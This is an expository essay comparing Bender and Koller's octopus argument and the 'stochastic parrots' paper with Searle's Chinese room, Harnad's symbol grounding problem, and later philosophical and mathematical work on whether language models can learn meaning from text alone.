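The argument does not apply to any system that gets something besides form, and Bender and Koller accept many kinds of additional information. Their examples include photographs paired with text, and records of dialogue annotated to show whether each exchange succeeded, with signals as slight as a listener's eye gaze or signs of stress. They call this an exciting line of research and expect a learner with more such information to learn more facets of meaning.

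They also exempt systems that train on reading comprehension tests. These tests consist of text, but someone has marked how pieces of the text relate, for example by labeling one sentence as following from another. A model that starts from BERT and trains further on such labels might learn some aspects of meaning. In practice, BERT often learned to exploit quirks of the tests instead. In 2019, Niven and Kao found that BERT's impressive score on one test of reasoning about arguments fell to chance once they added altered examples so that certain words no longer hinted at the answer.

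The hardest case to classify is the abbreviation "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"), which internet users put before a summary. Researchers had found that adding it to the end of a passage prompts a language model to summarize. According to Bender and Koller, one could say either that the model reliably finds summaries without understanding the text, or that declaring "tl;dr" to stand for a relation between two texts already goes beyond pure form.

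A colleague raised a similar problem about the Java test. Much of the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. A learner could therefore find examples of a program's behavior in the training text and might learn the meaning of Java from them. Bender and Koller accept this, but they say that the learner's developer would first have to equip it to recognize and interpret unit tests, which gives it partial grounding. It isn't obvious why a developer would have to do that. A model that only predicts text will predict the expected value in a unit test more accurately if it can work out what the function does, so ordinary training already rewards it for doing so. Experiments would be needed to find out whether models actually learn this way, but the example shows that a text file can contain more than form.

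These exemptions cover much of the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Human ratings of replies resemble the success annotations in a dialogue, checked answers to programming problems resemble unit tests, and pictures with captions are listed explicitly. The 2020 argument therefore leaves open whether an assistant can learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also discuss a possible counterexample. In 2018, researchers trained translation models on separate collections of text in two languages, without giving them any translations. If such models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, Bender and Koller write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that a defender could instead conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding either language. This reply protects the argument, but if defenders can always respond to a success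 by saying that the task didn't need understanding, then a lack of understanding no longer predicts which tasks a system will fail.

### More text

Bender and Koller also reject the common objection that the world contains enough text for a model to learn meaning. They argue that the amount is irrelevant, since the octopus can listen for as long as he likes and the training data in the Java and photograph tests is unlimited.

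Bender and Koller argue that O couldn't keep up a convincing conversation without learning meaning, however much text it had. People's lives keep changing, so they constantly have new things to say, and O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to respond sensibly to all of them. Memorizing a great many might earn a high score on tests that don't require perfection, but they say it wouldn't amount to anything like human understanding.

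The reply works against a learner that memorizes, but O had also worked out that messages about coconuts and ropes resemble messages about mangoes and nails. A learner that generalizes in this way can answer messages it has never seen without storing a reply to each. Later theoretical replies dispute how far it can generalize from text alone.

Bender and Koller accept that BERT has "probably learned something about meaning", in the sense that grammar also reflects something about meaning, and they say this reflection is very useful in applications. The "climbing" in their paper's title refers to research progress. Scores on language tasks were rising fast, which they compare to climbing a hill. They ask whether it is the right hill, and they recommend more humility about language and closer study of why systems succeed.

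### The parrot

In the 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell adopt the argument about form and meaning and then consider the people reading the output. Bender and colleagues begin with human conversation, in which people share some common ground and know that they share it. They have intents, and each keeps track of what the other is likely to know and think. We use the same abilities when the other person is absent. Someone reading a letter from a stranger forms a partial picture of who wrote it and what the writer took for granted, and uses that picture to interpret the words.

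We can't easily turn this off when a machine has produced the text. Bender and colleagues reprint an example in which researchers gave GPT-3 the opening of a question-and-answer session about a Russian mercenary group. The model continued in the same format and produced a career history for the group's leader, including a birth year, a seat in parliament, and the battalions he had commanded in several wars. It reads as if someone had looked the man up, and nothing in the wording indicates which details are true.

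"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model produces text without communicative intent or any model of the world or the reader's state of mind. The text's coherence is therefore "in the eye of the beholder". According to the paper, if one side of an exchange has no meaning to convey, the other side's sense of having understood an implied meaning is an illusion, which readers create with their own knowledge of language. The paper then defines a stochastic parrot as a system that stitches linguistic forms together "haphazardly", based on probabilities rather than meaning.

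The paper attributes all three absences to the same cause: the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and the machine can't do so. This is a fair reason to doubt that a text-only model has communicative intent. It is a weak reason to deny that the system has a model of the world, because it might build one to predict text without sharing thoughts with anyone. Bender and Koller had argued that text doesn't carry enough signal to link words to things. The 2021 paper also makes a claim about what is inside the machine, which researchers can check by examining its internals.

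"Haphazardly" is also an odd word here, because something that follows detailed information about which words go together isn't combining them haphazardly in the everyday sense. The word seems to mean that the procedure takes no account of what the text is about, but many readers will take it to mean that the output is random.

Bender and colleagues then connect meaning with responsibility. People are ready to treat any text in their own language as the words of someone who is accountable for them, but with synthetic text there may be no such person, as with the mistranslated Facebook greeting. Bender and colleagues write that accountability involves responsibility for truthfulness and also helps determine what words mean, since the same sentence can mean different things when different speakers say it.

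A footnote applies this point to larger systems that developers build to steer a language model's output toward a chosen topic or style. According to the footnote, such steering does not amount to an intent, and the test it proposes is whether the system, "or the organization deploying the system", is accountable for the truth of the output. A company can accept that responsibility without changing anything inside its product. The lack of accountability is thus partly a matter of law and business practice, and someone could remedy it without settling whether machines understand.

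At one point the paper treats a text's origin as enough to judge its credibility. In its example, people ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as tips on avoiding tax, knowing that the answer is "synthetic and therefore not credible". They still use it as a clue to what the training data contains and what they might search for next. That is a sensible way to treat an unverified lead. But the "therefore" needs support that the octopus example doesn't provide, because the octopus fails in one kind of situation and performs passably in others.

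### What Bender says the phrase means

The phrase soon spread beyond the paper, often as a dismissal of AI in general. In 2026, Bender and Mitchell both published updates on the analogy, which Salvaggio (2026) calls "increasingly contested" in *🎯🦜*. Mitchell's is titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". Salvaggio, an artist who writes about AI, had grown wary of the phrase himself. In an exchange with Bender that he reprinted in Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, he complained that using it brings a crowd of people insisting that this isn't how the models work.

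Bender also revisited the phrase that year in an interview with *IEEE Spectrum*. According to the summary in AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she said that it refers to large language models that generate synthetic text and was never a label for all AI. It doesn't apply to, for instance, a program that looks for tumors in scans. She also said that she meant it as a description of systems that produce fluent language without understanding what it means, not as an insult.

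Her explanation of why people think otherwise has hardly changed since the octopus story. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she says that we imagine a mind behind a text because people use context and knowledge when they produce language, but that there is no mind behind a chatbot's text. She partly blames companies for designing chatbots to write "I", although there is no "I" inside the system, and to show the row of dots that in a messaging app means another person is typing. These choices encourage the mistake, whereas in the octopus story A misleads herself with no help from anyone but O.

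In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that words like "reasoning", "hallucinating" and even "mistakes" promote misplaced trust in AI systems and draw attention away from the people who build and use them. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who name part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

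Bender and Inie also write that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. In 2020, by contrast, Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus's performance would reveal his lack of understanding. The two positions are compatible, but evidence that models have improved is relevant only to the 2020 prediction.

Bender made her strongest statement about correctness in a November 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College, "Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot". The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports her as saying that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a stock answer when shaken. "By chance" is a fair description of a text-only model if it means that predicting the next word doesn't involve checking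 whether a statement is true. The comparison with the toy suggests something much stronger, because a Magic 8 Ball gives the same range of answers whatever the question is. A language model's output depends on the question. "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" in a great deal of text, largely because Paris is the capital of France. A system that captures such patterns will be right more often than the toy, at least on subjects where its training text is mostly right.

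## Which premises changed between 1980 and 2020?

Bender and Koller discuss Searle briefly, just before they introduce the octopus. They agree with him about the room, writing that "no actual understanding happens anywhere inside the system", and they take this as a reason to design tests of machine understanding carefully. But they disagree with his assumption that the room's answers would be perfect. They expect a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it can't connect its words to the world.

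People who write about the two stories often miss this difference. An article in the New Statesman (2024) describes both as attempts to puncture the pretensions of the computer age, and Stephen Downes calls the octopus story essentially a version of the Chinese room. The computer scientist Julian Michael distinguishes them in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). On his reading, Searle claims that a machine following rules doesn't think even if it behaves perfectly, whereas the octopus story is about what a learning system would need in its training data.

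### Who wrote the rules

In Searle's story, programmers write the rule book. Schank's programmers knew what happens in restaurants and put some of that knowledge into the program. So the man in the room doesn't know what the symbols mean, but the people who wrote the rules he follows did. Bender and Koller observe that in much recent work, both the finished system and the process that builds it have access only to form. In their thought experiment, nobody who knows what the words refer to writes rules for the octopus, so it has to work them out from the messages.

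Searle could assume perfect answers because programmers who understand Chinese might, in principle, write everything the room needs into the rules. Without such programmers, the quality of the answers depends on how much a learner can extract from text, so Bender and Koller had to argue about that. The origin of the rules makes no difference to Searle, because he aimed his argument at every program.

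The two arguments also differ in what they say the machine lacks. In 1980, Searle argued that the room lacks intentionality. By 2010 he was also saying that running a program isn't enough for consciousness, a claim that his 1980 argument does not directly support, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and intents, and their octopus lacks knowledge of that relation. Their definition doesn't mention consciousness, so doubting that machines will ever be conscious is not in itself a reason to accept the octopus argument.

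### Harnad's dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) links the two arguments. Harnad knew Searle's argument well because he edited *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that published it, as he discusses in the interview *Steven Harnad*. He treats the Chinese room as one example of a more general problem, which is how the meanings of symbols could belong to the symbol system itself. Such a system consists of tokens, such as marks on paper, and explicit rules for combining them by shape. People can interpret the whole system as being about something, but the interpretation comes from them, as the meanings of the words in a book come from its readers.

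Harnad's own example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from it would look up one string of characters and find only more strings to look up. This is difficult but perhaps not hopeless, because cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in roughly this way. But they already had a first language, experience of the world, and some idea of what an ancient culture was likely to write about. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary, and adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. Thirty years later, Bender and Koller said much the same about the amount of text a language model trains on.

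The student with the dictionary has a human brain, and therefore whatever causal powers Searle thinks brains have, but doesn't know what any of the words stand for. Neither does the man in the Chinese room. Searle says that memorizing the program won't teach the man Chinese, and he takes this to show something about programs. But the man might also be ignorant simply because nobody has ever shown him a hamburger and the Chinese word for it together. Bender and Koller develop this second explanation, which the dictionary example separates from Searle's.

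Harnad proposes connecting some of the words to the senses. A person sees many horses, along with mules and donkeys, and learns which features of shape reliably distinguish the horses. The word "horse" then becomes the name of that category. If the person learns "stripes" in the same way, the definition "zebra = horse & stripes" is enough for them to recognize a zebra without having seen one before. So most words can get their meaning from other words, as long as a basic set gets its meaning some other way.

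Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the sensory categories. He didn't count such networks as symbol systems, and he thought they escaped the grounding problem as long as they weren't expected to be symbol systems. Today's language models are neural networks, so his definition doesn't straightforwardly cover them. The dictionary example still seems relevant, because it concerns what a learner has to learn from, and a text-only model has only words. Bender and Koller also require more than Harnad's remedy provides. A system that could pick out every coconut on the beach would have grounded the word "coconut", but it might be unable to infer why A was writing to it about coconuts.

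Harnad also comes between the other two on behavior. He noted that programs of his time could seem intelligent and then reveal their "utter stupidity". A program might describe a scene and answer questions about it, yet fail to infer that a phone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He blamed such lapses on ungrounded symbols. However, he wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for explaining minds. If ungrounded symbols could do everything engineers wanted, he saw no reason to demand that they mean anything.

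### The arguments side by side

| | Searle, 1980 | Harnad, 1990 | Bender and Koller, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The claim that running the right program is enough for a mind | The theory that the mind is a symbol system | The claim that systems trained only to predict text learn meaning |
| What is missing | Intentionality | A link from symbols to things that doesn't depend on an interpreter | The relation between expressions and intents, and between expressions and their standing meanings |
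| Why it is missing | The nature of computation: programs handle symbols by shape | Definitions lead only to more symbols | The training data: text contains only form |
| What would supply it | Causal powers equal to the brain's | Sensory categories for a basic set of words | Data that also reflects the world or speakers' intents |
| Predicted behavior | None; the answers may be perfect | Sudden lapses are likely | Failure on a sufficiently sensitive test |
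| What could count against it | An argument that the right program is enough for meaning | A purely symbolic system that, once connected to cameras, identifies things as well as people do | A text-only system that keeps passing open-ended tests |

Test results can't count against Searle's main claim, because he assumed perfect results. He left scientists the question of which materials can produce a mind, but whatever they found, he would still deny that a program is enough.

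Test results can bear on Bender and Koller's claim. If a system without meaning must eventually fail, then a text-only system that never failed would have learned meaning. But nobody can give a system every test. Michael points out that the prediction is quite weak, since it is only that the system will fail some test, and passing any particular test doesn't refute that.

Researchers can also lose faith in a test once a machine passes it. The questions in the Winograd Schema Challenge were meant to require common sense and to be impossible to answer with simple statistics. At a 2015 symposium, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. She replied that in that case the challenge "is not the test we thought it was". By 2020, systems were scoring over 90 percent on one version, and other researchers had found quirks that made the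 questions easier than intended, so her caution was justified. Michael agrees that such caution is often sensible, but adds that no evidence could persuade someone who always responds this way.

Bender and Koller emphasized different things when they discussed the paper online at the 2020 conference. According to Michael, Koller wrote that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that has seen only form. Bender wrote that the story was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input, and that whether the octopus could fool A wasn't really the point. Behavioral evidence could refute Koller's statement but could hardly count against Bender's. In this respect her position is close to Searle's, although her reason concerns the data and his concerns the program.

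### Two sums

Both papers contain an example from arithmetic. Searle says a computer given the question "2 plus 2 equals?" will print the right digit without knowing which number it stands for, or even that it stands for anything. He thinks the symbols have no interpretation at all for the computer, not just that it lacks some extra information about how people interpret them.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and printed five continuations, none of which gave eight. Four gave other numbers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a story without giving a number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model.

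Searle's machine adds correctly without understanding anything, so in his view a correct answer isn't evidence of understanding. Bender and Koller attribute GPT-2's wrong answers to its lack of meaning. They describe arithmetic as an external world that a system must connect to language before it can give the answer. But Searle's example suggests that arithmetic is a poor choice here, because a machine can do it well by form alone. A child can add 27 and 38 by writing down the 5 from 15 and carrying the 1, even if the child sees the digits only as shapes. The answer to a written sum is also text, unlike a physical object, so a model's training data could contain many worked examples. The argument about form and meaning therefore gives no good reason to expect every text-only model to fail at sums.

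Michael raises a different objection, which is that GPT-2 was trained to predict the next words on web pages, and those words need not be true. In one of the five continuations, a character says "seven" and another, Elsa, starts discussing the scoring of a game. This gets the sum wrong but is fairly plausible as amateur fiction. He gives a similar example from Allyson Ettinger's tests of BERT, in which the model's top choice to complete "A robin is not a" was "robin". This may show that BERT can't tell true statements from false ones, or only that nobody had trained it to prefer the true ones. Michael notes that even a model that somehow copied a human atom for atom would fail if we expected its predictions of web text to be true.

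The octopus doesn't have this excuse, because he has practiced the task he faces, predicting what B would say. So the objection counts against the GPT-2 experiment more than against the thought experiment. Michael also reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen soon got correct answers to such sums from GPT-3. Searle could have accepted this without changing his mind. Bender and Koller would have to say either that GPT-3 had learned something about numbers from text or that doing sums doesn't require meaning. If they say the latter, GPT-2's mistakes were never good evidence.

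### A robot, a perfect text model and a copied brain

If a language system controlled a robot with cameras, Searle would say, as he did in answer to the robot reply, that the cameras just send in more symbols. Bender and Koller's argument would no longer apply if something linked what the cameras show to the words. Without that link, the robot would be no better off than their imagined system, which has a collection of text and a separate collection of unlabeled photographs. If the robot could sort, handle, name and describe things as people do, it would pass what Harnad calls the Total Turing Test. He would then accept that its symbols were grounded, though he says this would not guarantee that it had captured subjective meaning.

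Present-day agents are in between. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it, which gives it some feedback on what "delete" means. They think this weakens the premise of the octopus argument. But they add that the feedback reaches the model mostly as text and changes its parameters only if developers use it for further training. Searle would presumably regard this feedback as another batch of symbols coming into the room.

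If a text-only model answered every question correctly, Searle would see it as another Chinese room, with a rule book that a machine learned, and would still say that nothing in it understands. Bender and Koller predicted that no such model could exist. If one did, they would have to give up either the claim that text doesn't carry enough information for a model to learn meaning, or the claim that a system without meaning will eventually fail. Bender's comments at the conference suggest that she would give up the second. She would then agree with Searle that the model understands nothing, but her reason would be that it was trained only on text, while he would say that no program understands, whatever it was trained on.

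According to van Duijn and colleagues, current models can pass the Turing test, which makes the debate less hypothetical than it was in Searle's time. But people mostly chat with assistants that have had further training, and passing for human in a conversation is much easier than answering everything correctly.

Finally, suppose a program copies the firing patterns in the brain of a native Chinese speaker. In his answer to the brain simulator reply, Searle denies that such a program understands Chinese, because it leaves out what the brain's chemistry does. Bender and Koller don't discuss this case, and the argument in their 2020 paper gives no reason to agree with him. The speaker learned Chinese by talking to people about things they could all see, and the program copies a brain that this experience shaped. If the program instead copied the brain of Harnad's student, who has only ever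 had a dictionary, Bender and Koller's argument would imply that neither the copy nor the student understands Chinese.

### What observers contribute

The two arguments are most alike in their claims about the people outside the machine. Searle writes that any intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them. He thinks this is a familiar habit, like saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open. We talk this way because we built the door for a purpose and extend our own intentionality to our tools. Bender and Koller say that the octopus's messages seem meaningful because A can make sense of them. Bender added at the conference that whenever we perceive words in a language we know, we also perceive meaning.

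Harnad called the same effect the "hermeneutic hall of mirrors", in which programmers see their own understanding reflected in a program's output. He thought researchers who taught sign language to apes had the same problem. He suggested that experimenters should perhaps train both apes and computers in Chinese code, so they would be less tempted to read too much into the results.

These are good descriptions of how people can go wrong, but they don't show that a machine's output has no meaning behind it. Readers also contribute to the meaning of messages from other people, as Bender and Koller emphasize. A did so both when B was on the line and after the octopus took over, so her contribution doesn't show which correspondent understood her. It explains why the octopus's messages would seem meaningful even if he understood nothing. We need another argument to show that he understands nothing.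 For this, Searle appeals to the nature of programs, while Bender and Koller appeal to the limits of text.

Downes is right that the stories are closely related, but their arguments differ. A philosopher who thinks that symbols get their meaning from causal connections with the world can reject Searle's argument and accept Bender and Koller's, since a text-only model may lack the right connections. Someone else could agree with Searle that no program understands anything and still expect a text-only model to give perfect answers one day. Downes also complains that arguments like Bender's are circular. The Churchlands made the same complaint about Searle's axiom that syntax isn't enough for semantics. For it to succeed against Bender and Koller, a critic would have to challenge a different assumption, that text contains too little information about the world for anyone to learn what the words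 mean.

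## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Some critics of Bender and Koller reject their definition of meaning because they think meaning lies mostly in how words relate to each other. Others accept that words need a connection to the world, but think a model's words could have that connection even if the model never learns what it is. A few researchers have tried to prove, in simplified settings, how much meaning a learner could recover from text.

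### The Thai library

In a 2023 blog post, "Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand", Bender put her readers in the octopus's position. She asked whether someone who knows no Thai could learn to understand written Thai in the library, given unlimited time and plenty of food. Bender has removed every book that contains pictures or writing in another language, and there is nobody to talk to.

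People suggested looking for an illustrated encyclopedia, or for scientific articles that contain a few English terms, but Bender had already ruled those out. They also suggested listing the most frequent strings and guessing that they are words like "and" or "to". She replied that this relies on what the reader already knows about languages, and that finding the word for "and" reveals little about a book's content.

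The library thought experiment extends Harnad's dictionary example by giving the reader much more text. It is persuasive because the frustration is easy to imagine, but it is weak evidence about machines. A person who learned some Thai there might have relied on outside knowledge, as Harnad's cryptologists do, so their success wouldn't show that a language model could do the same. Their failure wouldn't show much either, because no person can keep track of the patterns among millions of phrases, and a model in training does something like that. The thought experiment is about what a human reader could learn from the books, whereas Bender and Koller's claim is about what the books contain.

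### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, agree that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, but they deny that the word therefore has no meaning for him. Many meaningful terms don't refer to any existing object. Nobody can point to justice, and people can think about an accordion the size of an aphid although none exists. Even for a term like "postage stamp", the stamps people have seen can't determine its meaning. A country might issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages, and anyone who knows the term could recognize these as stamps without having considered them before.

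Piantadosi and Hill suggest that, roughly, something is a postage stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The meaning of "postage stamp" then depends on its connections with "pay", "letter" and "deliver". When credit cards changed how people pay, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with a card. This fits conceptual role theory, the philosophical view that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of other concepts.

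Text should contain much information about such roles, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare recovering the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity produces. On their view, whether a particular model has recovered the roles depends on how its internal states relate to each other, and the fact that it trained only on text doesn't settle the question.

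Piantadosi and Hill accuse Bender and Koller of assuming, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. This is only partly fair, since Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of what speakers intend to get across, and a speaker can intend to say something about justice. But the coconut and the photographs of dogs do test whether a learner can connect words to objects, and Piantadosi and Hill reasonably explain how someone could fail that test and still know something. People who don't know that water is H2O can't identify it by its chemistry, yet the word means something to them. Similarly, the octopus lacks one part of the role of "coconut" but has others. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have everything people have.

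A more serious difficulty is that one pattern of relations can fit different things. Suppose a learner knows that "north" is the opposite of "south" and "east" the opposite of "west", and that turning right takes you from north to east, from east to south, and so on. All of this would still hold if "north" meant east, "east" meant south, "south" meant west and "west" meant north. More text can help only by relating these words to other words. It might say that the sun sets in the west, but then the learner needs to know what "sun" means. Perhaps only one interpretation fits a whole language well, but that needs an argument.

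Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that indefinitely many networks of representations are internally coherent, so something besides coherence has to pick out one that suits our world. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), even inferentialism, the view that words get their meaning from the inferences people draw with them, requires some contact with the world, such as pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat".

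By Piantadosi and Hill's standard, a reader in the library who somehow worked out how all the Thai words relate to each other would have learned part of their meaning, and a few captioned pictures might then teach the reader much of the rest. Bender could reply that the reader understood nothing before seeing the pictures, and still agree with Piantadosi and Hill about everything the reader could do before and after.

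### Words with a history

Another reply doesn't require the model to know anything about coconuts. Suppose ants at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand while your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. Yet Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which made the same mistake, so his one substantial belief about Peano actually describes Gödel.

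Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use this example to introduce computer scientists to externalism, which some philosophers had already invoked to defend the robot reply to Searle. Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about trees. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false. So their word "beech" must refer to beeches, and it does so partly because they rely on experts to say which trees are beeches.

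Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that language models receive more than form, because the strings they receive have been used by people to refer to things. The strings have that history whether or not the model can trace it. If a model trains on the sentence Luke read and then repeats it, its word "Peano" may refer to Peano, provided the model counts as part of the same linguistic community.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models' words refer. The main doubt is whether models have the right intentions, since a speaker may have to intend, at least implicitly, to use a name as others use it. Young children seem to manage this without being able to say anything coherent about reference, and Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) responds that their view doesn't follow directly from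 externalism. Someone can intend to refer to the mathematician Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so this ignorance doesn't show that reference requires no intention. This seems right, so the history of a word might be necessary for reference without being enough.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a different problem. Inherited histories explain how a model's words may connect to earlier human uses, but they don't fully describe the model itself. For instance, a poor model and an excellent one trained on the same web pages inherit the same histories, so those histories can't explain any difference between them.

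Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment that challenges the conclusion of Bender's library example. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He learns to use it competently and writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano. Like the reader in the library, Izzy has only text, but unlike the reader, he can send messages and see how people respond. He is also human, and many people will credit him with intentions for that reason alone.

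None of this explains how the reader in the library could learn Thai. If the reader copied out a Thai sentence about Peano, the name in the copy might refer to Peano even if the reader did not know it was a name. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge in a footnote that Bender and Koller ask whether a model could learn the relation between words and the world, while their own question is whether the model's words have such a relation. They also leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. A model's sentence could therefore mean something in English even if nobody, including the model, meant anything by it.

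### Getting things wrong

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a connection to the world can pass through other people's words, but they require that anything representing the world also be able to misrepresent it. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. Certain cells in the visual part of the brain can misrepresent what is there, because evolution selected them to detect edges and they sometimes fire when there is no edge. On the theories of representation they draw on, a state is about something when it carries information about that thing and has a history of selection or learning that gives it a function.

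Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models meet the first condition at second hand, as most people do when they talk about enriched uranium, which they know of only from others. The second condition is harder to meet because a model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and a false sentence can be an excellent prediction. But developers often train a model further on human ratings of its answers, and they usually ask the raters to consider truthfulness. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false one is a failure and not just an unlikely string. The model can have this function without performing it well, just as an animal that keeps mistaking harmless noises for predators still represents predators.

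On this account, a system that learns only to match photographs with captions isn't grounded, because nothing in its training obviously gives it the job of getting facts right. Giving instructions to a robot doesn't ground a language model either, if nobody trains the model on whether the robot's actions succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding.

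The raters are a weak point in the argument because they reward what they believe to be true, and they can be wrong or in a hurry. Someone could therefore argue that the model's job is to produce answers that raters approve of, even if those answers are convincing falsehoods. The developers may have intended to teach truthfulness, but only the ratings reach the model. A theory that assigns jobs on the basis of history needs a way to decide whether the developers' intention or the raters' approval determines the model's job.

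Human ratings fall outside Bender and Koller's argument, so this case doesn't contradict it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that a text-only model could acquire a suitable function in narrow domains. For example, predicting the next move in written records of a game may require learning its rules. If so, that would be a small counterexample to Bender and Koller's argument.

They say they are not writing about understanding, since cells that represent edges don't understand edges. Suppose an attendant in the Thai library rang a bell whenever the reader wrote something true. The reader might eventually learn to write mostly true sentences without knowing what any of them was about. On this account, those sentences could be about the world, and Bender could still say that the reader doesn't understand Thai.

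### What a learner can recover from true statements

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) uses mathematics to study how much a learner could work out from text. It starts from the unit tests that had complicated Bender and Koller's Java example. A test such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" suggests that two expressions have the same value, because programmers usually write tests that they expect to pass. Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner that can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a correct answer. Real text provides much less information than this. The learner succeeds if it can represent each expression in a way that shows, for every context, which expressions are equal.

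Whether the learner can tell which expressions are equal depends on whether each expression keeps its value wherever it appears. In a language that contains only sums, "2+6" always has the same value. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals "2+6". It gets "no" for the digits 0 to 7 and "yes" for 8, so it assigns 8 to "2+6". The same search for "5+3" also stops at 8, so the learner concludes that the two sums are equal. This method works for every language whose expressions keep their value, because the search ends at the latest when it reaches the original expression.

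The learner has learned which expressions are equal, which was the task, but not that 8 is the number of arms on an octopus. Bender and Koller could accept the proof and still deny that the learner knows what "8" means.

In a language with variables, the same expression can have different values. After "x = 2", the expression "x + 6" has the value 8, and after "x = 3" it has the value 9. To show that true answers are sometimes not enough to learn such languages, Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of programs with a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program checks whether some number n is less than M, and the learner has to work out when the check is true. Suppose the learner asks about 10, 500 and 1,000, and the check is true each time. M might be infinite, which would make the check true for every n, or it might be 1,001, which would make the check false from 1,001 onwards.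 Asking about larger numbers doesn't help, because M could always be one more than the largest number the learner has tried.

Merrill and colleagues take this as support for Bender and Koller, although they say they haven't proved anything about natural languages. The result is less damaging than it sounds, because even a programmer who understood every symbol in these programs couldn't discover whether M is infinite by asking such questions. The proof also requires the learner to be right about every number, however large. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million.

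### Entailment from probabilities

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reached a more optimistic result by considering why people say what they say. They studied entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat".

They begin with very simple speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose a third of the speakers believe John has no cats, a third believe he has one, and a third believe he has two. The language has only three sentences: "John has no cats", "John has a cat" (meaning at least one) and "John has two cats". Every text is two sentences long. Speakers who believe he has two cats believe two of these sentences, so they can write four different texts. Each makes up a quarter of what they write,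 or 1/12 of all texts. Speakers who believe he has one cat can only write "John has a cat" twice.

A text that says "John has two cats" and then "John has a cat" has a probability of 1/12, the same as one that says "John has two cats" twice. A text that says "John has a cat" twice has a probability of 5/12, but one that says "John has a cat" and then "John has two cats" has a probability of only 1/12. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove that for such speakers, one sentence entails another exactly when the first is as likely to be followed by the second as to be repeated. So a learner could discover that "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the reverse, just by counting texts.

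Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore concerns speakers who try to be informative without wasting effort, a picture of conversation that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. For these speakers, x entails y if and only if

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

Here p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(x, end) is the probability that it consists of x alone. Roughly, the equation holds when saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice. According to a later correction, it can also hold when y nearly contradicts x.

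All this assumes a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting alone would take about 10^10 sentences, roughly the amount of text GPT-3 was trained on. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as much. A model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the researchers doubted that existing models did this well enough, partly because the test depends on how likely people are to say the same thing twice in a row, which people rarely do.

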